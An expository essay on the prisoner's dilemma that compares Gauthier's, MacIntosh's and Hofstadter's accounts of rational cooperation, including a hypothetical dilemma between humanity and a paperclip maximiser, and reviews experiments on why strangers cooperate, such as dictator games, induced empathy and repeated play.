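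Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be good for her to have at the time she acts. She could then hand over the coconut. This would undermine, however, his defence of keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people when they make agreements, but someone who can break a promise quickly and secretly would be better off at that moment without the disposition, so the narrower principle would let her break her word.

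Parfit has another example, borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug was sensible, but while he is under its influence, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Suppose the robber saw him take the drug and already knows that threats are useless, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Gauthier's view still implies that burning them is rational, because it results from a useful disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

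Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality. Parfit answers that this might make the belief useful without making it true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear pink bow ties, people would benefit from believing this, but the belief would still be false. Parfit thinks Gauthier has shown, at most, that believing it is always rational to keep such promises would be a useful illusion.

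This objection to Gauthier's theory of rationality is convincing, but it doesn't show that the disposition is bad to have. Parfit points out that the ordinary theory of self-interest also recommends acquiring it, if we can. If humanity and the maximiser both became visibly constrained, they would save 2 billion people and make two paperclips. Parfit would say that each side had acted irrationally at the last step, but each would still have done better than if both had been rational throughout.

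It is harder to explain how a player who stays free to choose would ever reach that result. *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) argues that, by Gauthier's own principle, Ruth should change her disposition again. Her current disposition is useful until Daniel has made his choice. After that it can only make her forgo a gain, so the most useful one for her is now to defect. If Daniel foresees this, he won't cooperate. She could reassure him by making her disposition impossible to change, but then it would force her to cooperate without giving her a reason to.

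MacIntosh proposes that Ruth change what she wants. If she comes to prefer cooperating with people who have suitable preferences, she can cooperate because that is what she most wants to do. She also has no reason to change back once Daniel has chosen. MacIntosh counts a set of preferences as rational if no other set would serve those same preferences better, and defecting would now be a loss by Ruth's new preferences.

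This is neat, but it gives up true cooperation, because Ruth no longer prefers (D, C) to (C, C) when Daniel is the right kind of partner. She is in the same position as the prisoner who made herself care about Daniel, except that she now values cooperating with him and needn't care about his welfare. In the paperclip case, people would have to come to prefer an outcome in which a billion more of them died, as long as the maximiser had suitable preferences. It isn't clear that anyone could do this, however useful it might be.

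### Reasoning alike

Douglas Hofstadter thought that players could cooperate without changing their dispositions or preferences, simply by noticing that they are reasoning about the same problem. In a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each had to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that one choice applied in a game with each of the other nineteen. For each pair, mutual cooperation paid each player $3, mutual defection paid each $1, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing.

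If everyone chose C, each would get 57 dollars. If everyone chose D, each would get 19. A single defector among nineteen cooperators would get 95, and the others 54 each. The letter asked the friends to get as much money as possible for themselves, and told them not to consult each other or expect to share their winnings later. (Hofstadter wished afterwards that he had also told them to disregard guilt and moral feelings.)

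Five of the first seven friends he describes defected, and one of the two who cooperated had tossed a coin. Most of the defectors gave the dominance argument in some form. One said he was being asked to press one of two buttons, and D would earn more money whatever the others did. Another had lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't see how his choice would affect anybody else's.

Hofstadter thinks they overlooked that if reason requires a particular answer, every rational player will find it, just as two pupils in different states who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. So either all rational players choose C or all of them choose D. A rational player should therefore compare these two outcomes and choose C, because everyone gets more if all choose C. Hofstadter calls people who reason this way *superrational*. He stresses that no player influences any other, any more than one pupil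 influences the other's arithmetic.

Cooperation can be the better choice even if the players aren't certain that they reason alike. Collins works this out for a case in which two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Let m be the probability that the two choices match. A prisoner who confesses expects 5m years in prison, and one who stays silent expects 10 − 9m, so silence is better when m is above about 0.71. By the same method, Ruth should stay silent in Table A when m is above 5/6, and humanity should cooperate with the paperclip maximiser when m is above 3/4.

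Collins thinks these calculations mistakenly treat one prisoner's choice as if it depended on the other's. Suppose a prisoner has concluded that both will stay silent. Because the choices are causally independent, she can save herself a year by confessing without making her partner confess, so her plan to stay silent is unstable.

Hofstadter's defenders can reply that a prisoner's thought of switching is also reasoning. If it persuades her to confess, it will persuade her partner too, so both will serve five years and she will never be the only one to confess.

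Collins and a superrational player can accept all the same facts about the two prisoners and still disagree about how to use them. Collins holds the probability of the partner's silence fixed when comparing silence with confessing, because neither move can change it. A superrational player treats her own decision as evidence of her partner's, so she uses a high probability when she considers silence and a low one when she considers confessing. Confessing is better at any fixed probability, but silence can be better if the probability may vary with her decision.

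The example of dividing 507 by 13 also counts against Hofstadter. The pupils get the same answer because the rules of arithmetic determine it, and they can't choose a different one because it would be better if everyone reached it. If the dominance argument is correct, all rational players will reason alike and choose D. Their similarity shows only that their answers will match, so Hofstadter needs a separate argument that they may choose an answer by comparing the results of everyone giving it.

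Hofstadter's argument is strongest for two copies of the same person, or two machines running the same program. Their decisions might match almost every time, so each has some reason to expect the other to choose as it does. Ordinary strangers are much less alike. Even Hofstadter's friends, bright people he thought roughly equal in intelligence, reached different answers.

The maximiser could reason as we do without sharing our values, since its payoff table has the same structure as ours, with paperclips in place of lives. But its different origin may lead it to make decisions very differently, so it might be less like us than any stranger. One commenter on Read the Sequences concluded that humanity should cooperate if it has strong reason to think both sides will decide the same way, and defect if their decisions have no such connection. This doesn't resolve the disputed step, but it correctly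 identifies what humanity would need to know before superrationality could help.

### Whether this is true cooperation or prudence

Players who follow Gauthier or Hofstadter meet the definition of true cooperation, because they would be pleased if a clerk mistakenly recorded their silence as a confession. But each of these players set out to do as well as possible for herself, so she may have done no more than pursue her own interests indirectly.

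We can separate the proposals by asking what Ruth would do if she learned, before choosing, that Daniel had already stayed silent:

| Why Ruth cooperates | Does she still prefer (D, C)? | If she knows he has already stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| She has Gauthier's disposition | Yes | Stays silent, as long as she keeps the disposition |
| She has changed her preferences, as MacIntosh recommends | No | Stays silent if his preferences suit hers |
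| She thinks they reason alike | Yes | Has no reason left to stay silent |

A superrational player believes that she and Daniel will make the same choice, so she doesn't think she can get (D, C). She picks the better of the two outcomes she considers possible. This is prudence combined with the controversial view that her choice is evidence of Daniel's. Once she knows what Daniel has done, her choice is no longer evidence of his, and she can take the extra two years.

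Gauthier's player comes closer to what people admire. She knows that she could go free, and she gives that up by staying silent. Her own interests explain why she became that sort of person, but not what she does once Daniel has chosen. She keeps to her part because she is disposed to, rather than because she is acting on Daniel's goals, as Pettit's goal-displacing commitment would allow.

These proposals don't require shared values, but they require a player to know things about her partner that a caring player often doesn't need to know. In Table A, a prisoner who cares enough about her partner stays silent whatever he is like. A constrained maximiser first has to learn whether her partner is constrained too, and a superrational player has to know that her partner thinks as she does.

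### Cooperating with a player whose goal seems worthless

Even if humanity had a good argument for cooperating, some people would think it wrong to let a billion people die so that an alien could have two paperclips. One might reply that the alien's wishes should count for something, however strange. The philosopher Carlsmith defends a moderate version of this view in *Being nicer than Clippy*. He thinks a nice person gives others' preferences some weight in their own right, even when she sees no value in what they want. She doesn't kill or enslave them, and she helps them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice, but she doesn't adopt their goals.

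He imagines a friendly, law-abiding group of people who like paperclips and spend their money making them. Their neighbours may find this a waste, but in a liberal society people don't interfere with each other's harmless hobbies. Similarly, he thinks someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers should probably leave most of it alone, even if she could turn its factories to better use.

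Carlsmith's view doesn't imply that humanity should cooperate in Yudkowsky's case, because a billion lives is a large sacrifice. Giving the maximiser's preferences some weight means having a positive concern weight, and any weight below 500 million lives per paperclip leaves humanity in the dilemma. If defecting only saved people a minor inconvenience, a little niceness might be enough to make them cooperate. But they would then prefer (C, C), so niceness would remove the dilemma, as affection does.

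Carlsmith also thinks that people should respect what belongs to others, whatever they think of how the owners use it. This principle limits how someone may pursue her goals without requiring her to value paperclips. If the substance that humanity could seize belonged to the maximiser, taking it would be theft, and a person might refuse to steal it while still preferring the outcome of the theft. Yudkowsky doesn't say who owns the substance in his story. Even if the maximiser did own it, many people would think that saving a billion lives justified taking it.

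Carlsmith distinguishes meaningless goals from evil ones, and an evil goal can change whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other player wants to torture people, and each unit of its payoff is as bad as the loss of w billion lives. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 − 2w to humanity, and mutual defection is worth 1 − w. If w is below 1, humanity still prefers mutual cooperation, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If w is above 1, humanity prefers mutual defection because helping the torturer does more harm than the extra cures do good, so mutual cooperation no longer benefits both players.

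In the paperclip case, both sides gain from mutual cooperation, but whether humanity makes a sacrifice by cooperating depends on how the dispute about symmetry is resolved. If the maximiser's move has no connection with humanity's, cooperating saves a billion fewer people and adds two paperclips to the maximiser's total. Someone who keeps her promises as strictly as Beth might accept even that loss if humanity had given its word, but most people would find accepting it monstrous. If the two moves are sure to match, and Hofstadter is right about how to use that fact, humanity saves a billion more people by cooperating than by defecting. It can then cooperate for the sake of those people and regard the paperclips as a harmless side effect.

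## Finding out from experiments why people cooperate

Experimenters can't pair people with an opponent whose values are as alien as a paperclip maximiser's, but they can pay two strangers to play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously. Many of them cooperate. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) found cooperation rates between 28 and 64 percent across eight such games in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. They point out that their payoffs are sums of money and make no claim about how the money relates to utility.

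The players therefore faced a dilemma in money, but not necessarily in their own preferences. Suppose Table A lists dollars and the experimenter sees only that a player chose C. She may be like Anna, who would rather have 3 dollars each than 5 for herself and nothing for her partner, or like Beth, who would rather have the 5 dollars but keeps to a principle. She may also have misread the table. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) adds care for the welfare of a group and a wish to uphold moral principles such as fairness to the motives of self-interest and concern for another person.

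### Asking players what they prefer

The most direct method is to ask players to rank the four outcomes. Someone who prefers mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the monetary payoffs. *Heterogeneous Preferences and Collective Action* (Ahn, Ostrom and Walker, 2003) used surveys and experiments to compare two models of what players in two-person dilemmas want, inequality aversion and linear concern. Inequality aversion accounted for a substantial part of the preferences and behaviour that self-interest couldn't explain, and linear concern didn't explain significantly more.

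Rankings give information that choices don't, but a player can claim to prefer mutual cooperation without giving anything up. Rankings are also ambiguous. Beth may rank "you defect and the other cooperates" last because she would hate to break her word, although she would be happy with the money. If we asked only about the four outcomes, we would count her as someone who cares about her partner. To avoid this, we would have to ask how she ranks the sums of money apart from how the players came to receive them.

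### Changing the payoffs

If players act on a certain degree of concern for their partner, they should cooperate more when they give up less by doing so or when it helps their partner more. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which cooperation rose with R, as the linear model predicts. Each of the 348 players made a single choice, with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. Afterwards they guessed what percentage of the others had cooperated, and these guesses fit the model much less well than the choices did.

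| R | Players who cooperated | Cooperators' average guess | Defectors' average guess | Concern needed if the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 47% | 28% | 2 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 35% | 1 |
| 5 | 51% | 65% | 30% | 1/2 |
| 6 | 60% | 68% | 43% | 1/5 |

(For R = 3, Charness and colleagues put the upper threshold at 1/2, but 3 + 3α exceeds 7 + α only when α is above 2.)

Players who expected a lot of cooperation were far more likely to cooperate. Among the 24 players who expected less than 10 percent of the others to cooperate, 4 percent cooperated, and all 12 players who expected at least 90 percent did. If players had linear concern, those who expected a lot of cooperation should have been less likely to cooperate, because when R is 3, 4 or 5, a player needs more concern to cooperate with a cooperator than the 1/5 she needs to cooperate with a defector.

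But the guesses came after the choices, so some players may have assumed that others had chosen as they did. Charness and colleagues checked this by asking 199 people who hadn't played to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess also rose with R, from 46 to 63 percent, so people expect higher payoffs to produce more cooperation even when they have no choice of their own to justify. That expectation doesn't explain the large gap between cooperators and defectors who faced the same payoffs. Charness and colleagues think beliefs and actions probably affect each other.

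Raising R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, both increases the gain from mutual cooperation and reduces the temptation to defect. Gächter and colleagues kept R at 500 points and varied the other payoffs separately. In their main experiments, they recruited 162 students and 160 online workers to play all eight games without learning any results between games, though 3 students and 39 workers dropped out. Another 1,609 online workers played one game each.

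The next table compares the games in pairs. The second column applies the linear model's cutoff formula to a player who thinks her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The other columns show the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points. All figures are averages calculated from the study's payoffs and rates.

| Change in payoffs | Rise in the concern needed | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
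|---|---|---|---|---|
| P goes from 200 to 400, and S doubles | 0.34 | −10 | −5 | −8 |
| T goes from 600 to 800 | 0.11 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| S falls, by 70 or 140 points | 0.06 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Changing P had a statistically significant effect in all three groups, while changing S had no significant effect in any. An earlier analysis of 73 games by the economist Friederike Mengel found that the risk of meeting a defector mattered most, but Gächter and colleagues show that this result disappears among the 36 games in which T > R > P > S and mutual cooperation gives the largest total.

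The temptation payoff, T, affected only the choices of people who played several games. They could see T change from one game to the next, and may have felt that they ought to respond to it. The lack of an effect among people who played once is only weak evidence against theories based on concern for others. The linear model predicts a modest effect of T here, about a third as large as the effect of P, and an experiment could easily miss it. The results as a whole roughly match the model's predictions, but they also fit many other theories.

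Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way to distinguish between the theories. In the games that Charness and colleagues used, two cooperators always got the same amount, so raising R increased both the total and the worse-off player's payoff without creating inequality. Schneider and Shields added a game in which mutual cooperation gave one player 4 and the other 6. A player who cares about the total should cooperate more in this game than when both get 4. The players who stood to get 4 cooperated significantly less, as we would expect if they disliked being behind.

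The players who stood to get 6, by contrast, cooperated more often than players in the equal game when replying to a partner who had cooperated, as though the larger total mattered to them. Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality is the main influence when both players choose at the same time. They also mention the simpler possibility that equal payoffs make mutual cooperation the obvious thing to expect.

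### Replying to a player who has cooperated

A player who chooses at the same time as her partner has to guess what the partner will do, so her choice reflects both her guess and her motives. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, removed the guess by having one player move second. Before seeing the first mover's choice, the second movers said what they would do if the first mover cooperated and what they would do if the first mover defected. The experimenters paid them according to the reply that matched the first mover's actual choice.

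In the first of two experiments, 106 online workers and 143 students finished the same eight games that Gächter and colleagues used. Their replies followed these patterns:

| Reply to cooperation, then to defection | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| C, then D | 38% | 37% |
| D, then D | 45% | 53% |
| C, then C | 12% | 7% |
| D, then C | 5% | 3% |

Linear concern alone cannot explain the replies of many of the people who cooperated only with cooperators. In three of the eight games, temptation is larger than fear, so it takes more concern to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. With T = 800, R = 500, P = 200 and S = 90, for example, the threshold is 0.73 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0.18 for cooperating with a defector. Anyone who cares enough to cooperate with a cooperator in that game should therefore cooperate with a defector too. Yet between 27 and 39 percent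 of the players in these three games cooperated with a cooperator and defected against a defector. Either a dislike of inequality or a rule about doing one's share would produce this pattern.

A strict rule doesn't fit most of the players either. Someone who refuses on principle to exploit a cooperator should refuse whatever the payoffs are, but only 13 percent of the online workers and 10 percent of the students cooperated conditionally in all eight games. More than 70 percent of each group changed their replies at least once. They tended to cooperate more when defecting would gain them less, and also when it would cost the first mover more. The effect of the first mover's loss is the more informative one, because a person whose principle simply has its price would respond to her own gain and ignore how much her partner stood to lose. (Among the online workers, this effect was statistically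 significant only in the games where mutual cooperation added little.)

Baader and colleagues noticed that selfish people who make mistakes might produce a similar pattern, because people are more likely to make mistakes when they lose fewer points by them. They therefore ran a second experiment in which 97 students decided how to reply to a cooperator in 64 different games. In 16 of these, T was below R, so the second mover earned 100 points more by cooperating than by defecting, and 97 percent cooperated. In another 16, she earned 100 points less by cooperating. If the students were selfish and cooperated only by mistake, about 3 percent should have cooperated in these games, the same share that defected in the first 16, but a substantial share did. Baader and colleagues treat this comparison as only a hint, because the students may have expected first movers to cooperate more often in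 some games than in others.

A fuller analysis allowed for those expectations. For 70 of the 97 second movers, the researchers could estimate an error rate and the weight each gave to the first mover's payoff. A model with only self-interest and error predicted 80 percent of their choices correctly, and adding concern for the first mover raised this to 89 percent. The weight was significantly above zero for 64 of the 70.

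On average, these 70 second movers gave 41 percent of their concern to the first mover, which corresponds to α = 0.69, barely above the 2/3 that a prisoner needs in Table A. This may be too high an estimate for people in general, because it leaves out 12 second movers who always maximised their own earnings and a smaller number who always cooperated. Across all the second movers, a given change in their own gain affected cooperation almost four times as much as the same change in the first mover's loss. If they all had the same α, it would be only about 1/4.

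The same experiment tested whether second movers were repaying a kindness. A first mover who cooperates gives up a certain P, so the size of the kindness depends on P. But the weight second movers put on the first mover's payoff changed significantly with P for only 4 of the 68 players the researchers could test. Most second movers therefore seem to have cared more about the final payoffs than about how generous the first mover had been. First movers, who could never end up ahead, put a slightly negative weight on the other player's payoff on average. People in these games seem to care more about a player who is behind them than about one who is ahead.

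### Giving without a partner

Another way to isolate concern is to remove the other reasons someone might cooperate. In a *dictator game*, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no decision to make. The giver can't hope for cooperation in return, and giving doesn't increase the total.

In an online experiment, 308 people in the United States played a version of the prisoner's dilemma and then a dictator game with a different partner. In the first game, each player had ten cents and could pass any part of it to the other, and the experimenters multiplied the amount passed by a number from 2 to 10. About 52 percent passed everything, 22 percent passed nothing and 19 percent passed exactly half. Choices in the two games correlated at 0.56. Nearly everyone who gave money in the dictator game had also cooperated in the first game, but some cooperators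 gave nothing.

Linear concern explains this lopsided pattern. In the dictator game, each cent costs the giver as much as it benefits the receiver, so she gives only if her concern weight is above 1. In the first game, she needs a weight above only 1/2 if the experimenters double what she passes, or 1/10 if they multiply it by ten. Someone with a weight of 0.6 would pass all her money in the first game and keep all of it in the dictator game.

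The people who passed half are harder to explain, because a player with linear concern should pass everything or nothing. The share who passed half also didn't change significantly with the multiplier. When the experimenters asked them why they passed half, 24 percent mentioned fairness, although passing half doesn't generally make the payoffs equal. Others said they expected their partner to pass half or didn't know what to expect, and 16 percent said they were compromising between generosity and self-interest. Some may have had no stable ranking of the outcomes and picked the middle of the scale.

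### Inducing compassion

All these methods measure the concern players already have. To find out whether compassion *causes* cooperation, an experimenter has to induce compassion in some players and not in others.

Batson and Moran (1999), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 undergraduate women play a prisoner's dilemma once. They led some of the women to feel empathy for the other player, and these women cooperated significantly more than the rest. Batson and Moran also described the game to some players as a social exchange and to others as a business transaction. The business description reduced cooperation only among the women who hadn't been led to feel empathy.

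Batson and Moran take this as a sign that altruism is a separate motive from morality. They suggest that people think moral rules apply less strictly in business, but don't stop caring about someone because they're doing business together. If that is right, changing the description could help us tell people like Anna from people like Beth, because it would weaken Beth's reason for cooperating but not Anna's. The evidence is thin, because with 60 players split into several groups, a moderate effect of the business description on the empathic women could have gone undetected.

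In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, Batson and Ahmad (2001) made cooperation harder to explain by telling another 60 undergraduate women, before they chose, that the other player had already defected. Of the women who had been led to feel empathy, 45 percent still cooperated, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

This result rules out several explanations that fit other experiments. The women couldn't have been hoping for mutual cooperation, since it was no longer possible, and they had no kindness to repay. A dislike of inequality can't explain their choice, since it never leads anyone to cooperate with a defector. Concern for the other player does explain it, if the women cared enough to rank (C, D) above (D, D). The linear model therefore explains this result better than the inequality model, though only for women who had just been made to feel compassion.

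The experiment doesn't show which kind of compassion motivated the women. Some may have wanted the other player to do well. Others may have wanted to avoid feeling bad about her. That would be sympathy in Sen's sense, and their goal would still be their own welfare. Some may instead have done what they guessed the experimenters hoped to see.

Later attempts to produce cooperation through empathy have had mixed results. *Empathy and cooperation vary with gender in Chinese junior high school adolescents* reviews several of them. In one study, empathy increased cooperation and made players more forgiving after a defection, but it had no significant effect in another experiment. Lv combined 11 studies and found no reliable relationship between empathy and cooperation, then ran four studies with college students in which empathy didn't effectively increase cooperation. In *The effect of partner-directed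 emotion in social exchange decision-making*, people who felt angry at their partner defected more than people in a neutral state, but people who felt sympathy didn't defect significantly less.

Dictator games give no clearer answer. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that inducing empathy did not affect giving in a game with real money. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (Klimecki, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) found that it increased giving substantially, and that people whose empathy rose more tended to increase their giving more. The 2016 study compared the same people with and without induced empathy, which makes a difference easier to detect but may also make it easier for participants to guess the experiment's purpose.

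A lasting disposition to feel empathy may have less effect than a feeling for one particular person. In *A dual-edged sword* (2007), people who described themselves as empathetic didn't cooperate more than others in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In larger groups, compassion for one person can work against cooperation. Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, argue that such compassion can threaten the common good more than selfishness does, much as Maria's love for her child did in Parfit's example.

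The 45 percent that Batson and Ahmad found in 2001 is therefore best read as showing that compassion can make people cooperate when nothing else would. We can't infer from it how often compassion explains cooperation between strangers who have no particular feelings about each other.

### When the players meet again

Selfish people may also cooperate if they expect to play again. Suppose two players play the game in Table A for dollars, with probability δ of another round after each one. Each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. A player who always cooperates expects to earn 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects at once earns 5 in that round and expects 2 in each later round, for a total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is (T − R)/(T − P) or more, which is 2/3 here. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium even between players who care only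 about money.

In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) asked whether people who cooperate in repeated games are unusually generous. They studied 278 people who played repeated games with a continuation probability of 7/8 and then a dictator game. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the group. The computer sometimes reversed a player's move, which made cooperation harder to maintain, and in the group where cooperating gave only 3 units, always defecting was the only equilibrium. Generosity in the dictator game predicted cooperation in that group but not in the others, where cooperation could be in a player's own interest. A large majority of players also said that their own long-term earnings mattered more to their cooperation than helping their partner, acting morally or avoiding upsetting their partner.

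Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, doubt that such correlations can settle the matter. In a mixed group, a selfish player may cooperate because she expects to meet generous people, and a generous player may stop cooperating because she expects to meet selfish ones, so their behaviour can look the same. To separate the two types, the researchers first asked each person how she would respond to a cooperator in a single game, and classed her as prosocial if she would cooperate and selfish if she would defect. They then formed groups of ten that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed, and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another.

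| Conditions | Cooperation in prosocial groups | Cooperation in selfish groups |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, and players know what kind of group they are in | 72% | 18% |
| δ = 0.6, and players don't know | 68% | 22% |
| δ high enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation | 85% | 40% |

With these payoffs, selfish players have a reason to cooperate only if δ is at least 0.67. Raising δ above that level roughly doubled cooperation in the selfish groups, so self-interest clearly explains some of it. But the prosocial groups still cooperated about twice as often as the selfish ones, and they cooperated a great deal even when self-interest gave them no reason to. This counts against the view that cooperation in repeated games depends only on players' concern for their own earnings. It doesn't contradict what Dreber and colleagues observed, since their players weren't sorted into selfish and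 prosocial groups and could have had strategic reasons to behave alike.

### Choices that fit both a changed goal and an as-if ranking

Kölle and colleagues assume that a player who cooperates with a cooperator prefers (C, C) to (D, C). They note that this preference could come from guilt, a dislike of inequality, a wish to reward kindness or a tendency to follow norms. Their prosocial players scored higher on a separate test of how closely people follow rules. Some of them may therefore have been less like Anna and more like Beth, who keeps to her rule even though she would rather have the larger sum.

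Varying the payoffs can expose Beth if her principle is narrow. But it can't expose a third player, Clara, who cares only about her own money and has decided to act in every situation as if she had Anna's preferences. Sen described this kind of as-if ranking. Clara does what Anna would do even if the experimenter doubles T, lets her move second or gives her a dictator game. The methods that exclude selfishness with errors work because that theory predicts different choices in at least some games. Anna and Clara make the same choices in every game, so running more games can't distinguish them.

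An experimenter could try a version of the clerk's mistake. In the games Dreber and colleagues studied, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players knew when it had reversed their own. Suppose it did this in a single game with the payoffs in Table A. A player and her partner both choose C, but the computer records her move as D, so she gets 5 dollars and her partner gets nothing. The experimenter then offers to correct the error if she pays 50 cents.

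Anna accepts, because correcting it raises the total from 5 dollars to 5.50. Beth refuses, because she has kept her word and would only lose money. The offer therefore lets us tell Anna and Beth apart, which an ordinary game doesn't. But Clara also pays the 50 cents, because she treats the offer like any other choice.

Clara's pleasure at the computer's error sets her apart. To detect it, the experimenter has to ask her how she feels or find some other sign, and her answer is reliable only if she isn't also answering as Anna would. Evidence about what causes her choices may help a little. If Clara adopted Anna's ranking out of principle, making her feel compassion for her partner shouldn't change what she does, but giving her a reason to doubt the principle should. But a player might instead adopt an as-if ranking out of compassion, and her choices would then respond to that feeling just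 as Anna's do.
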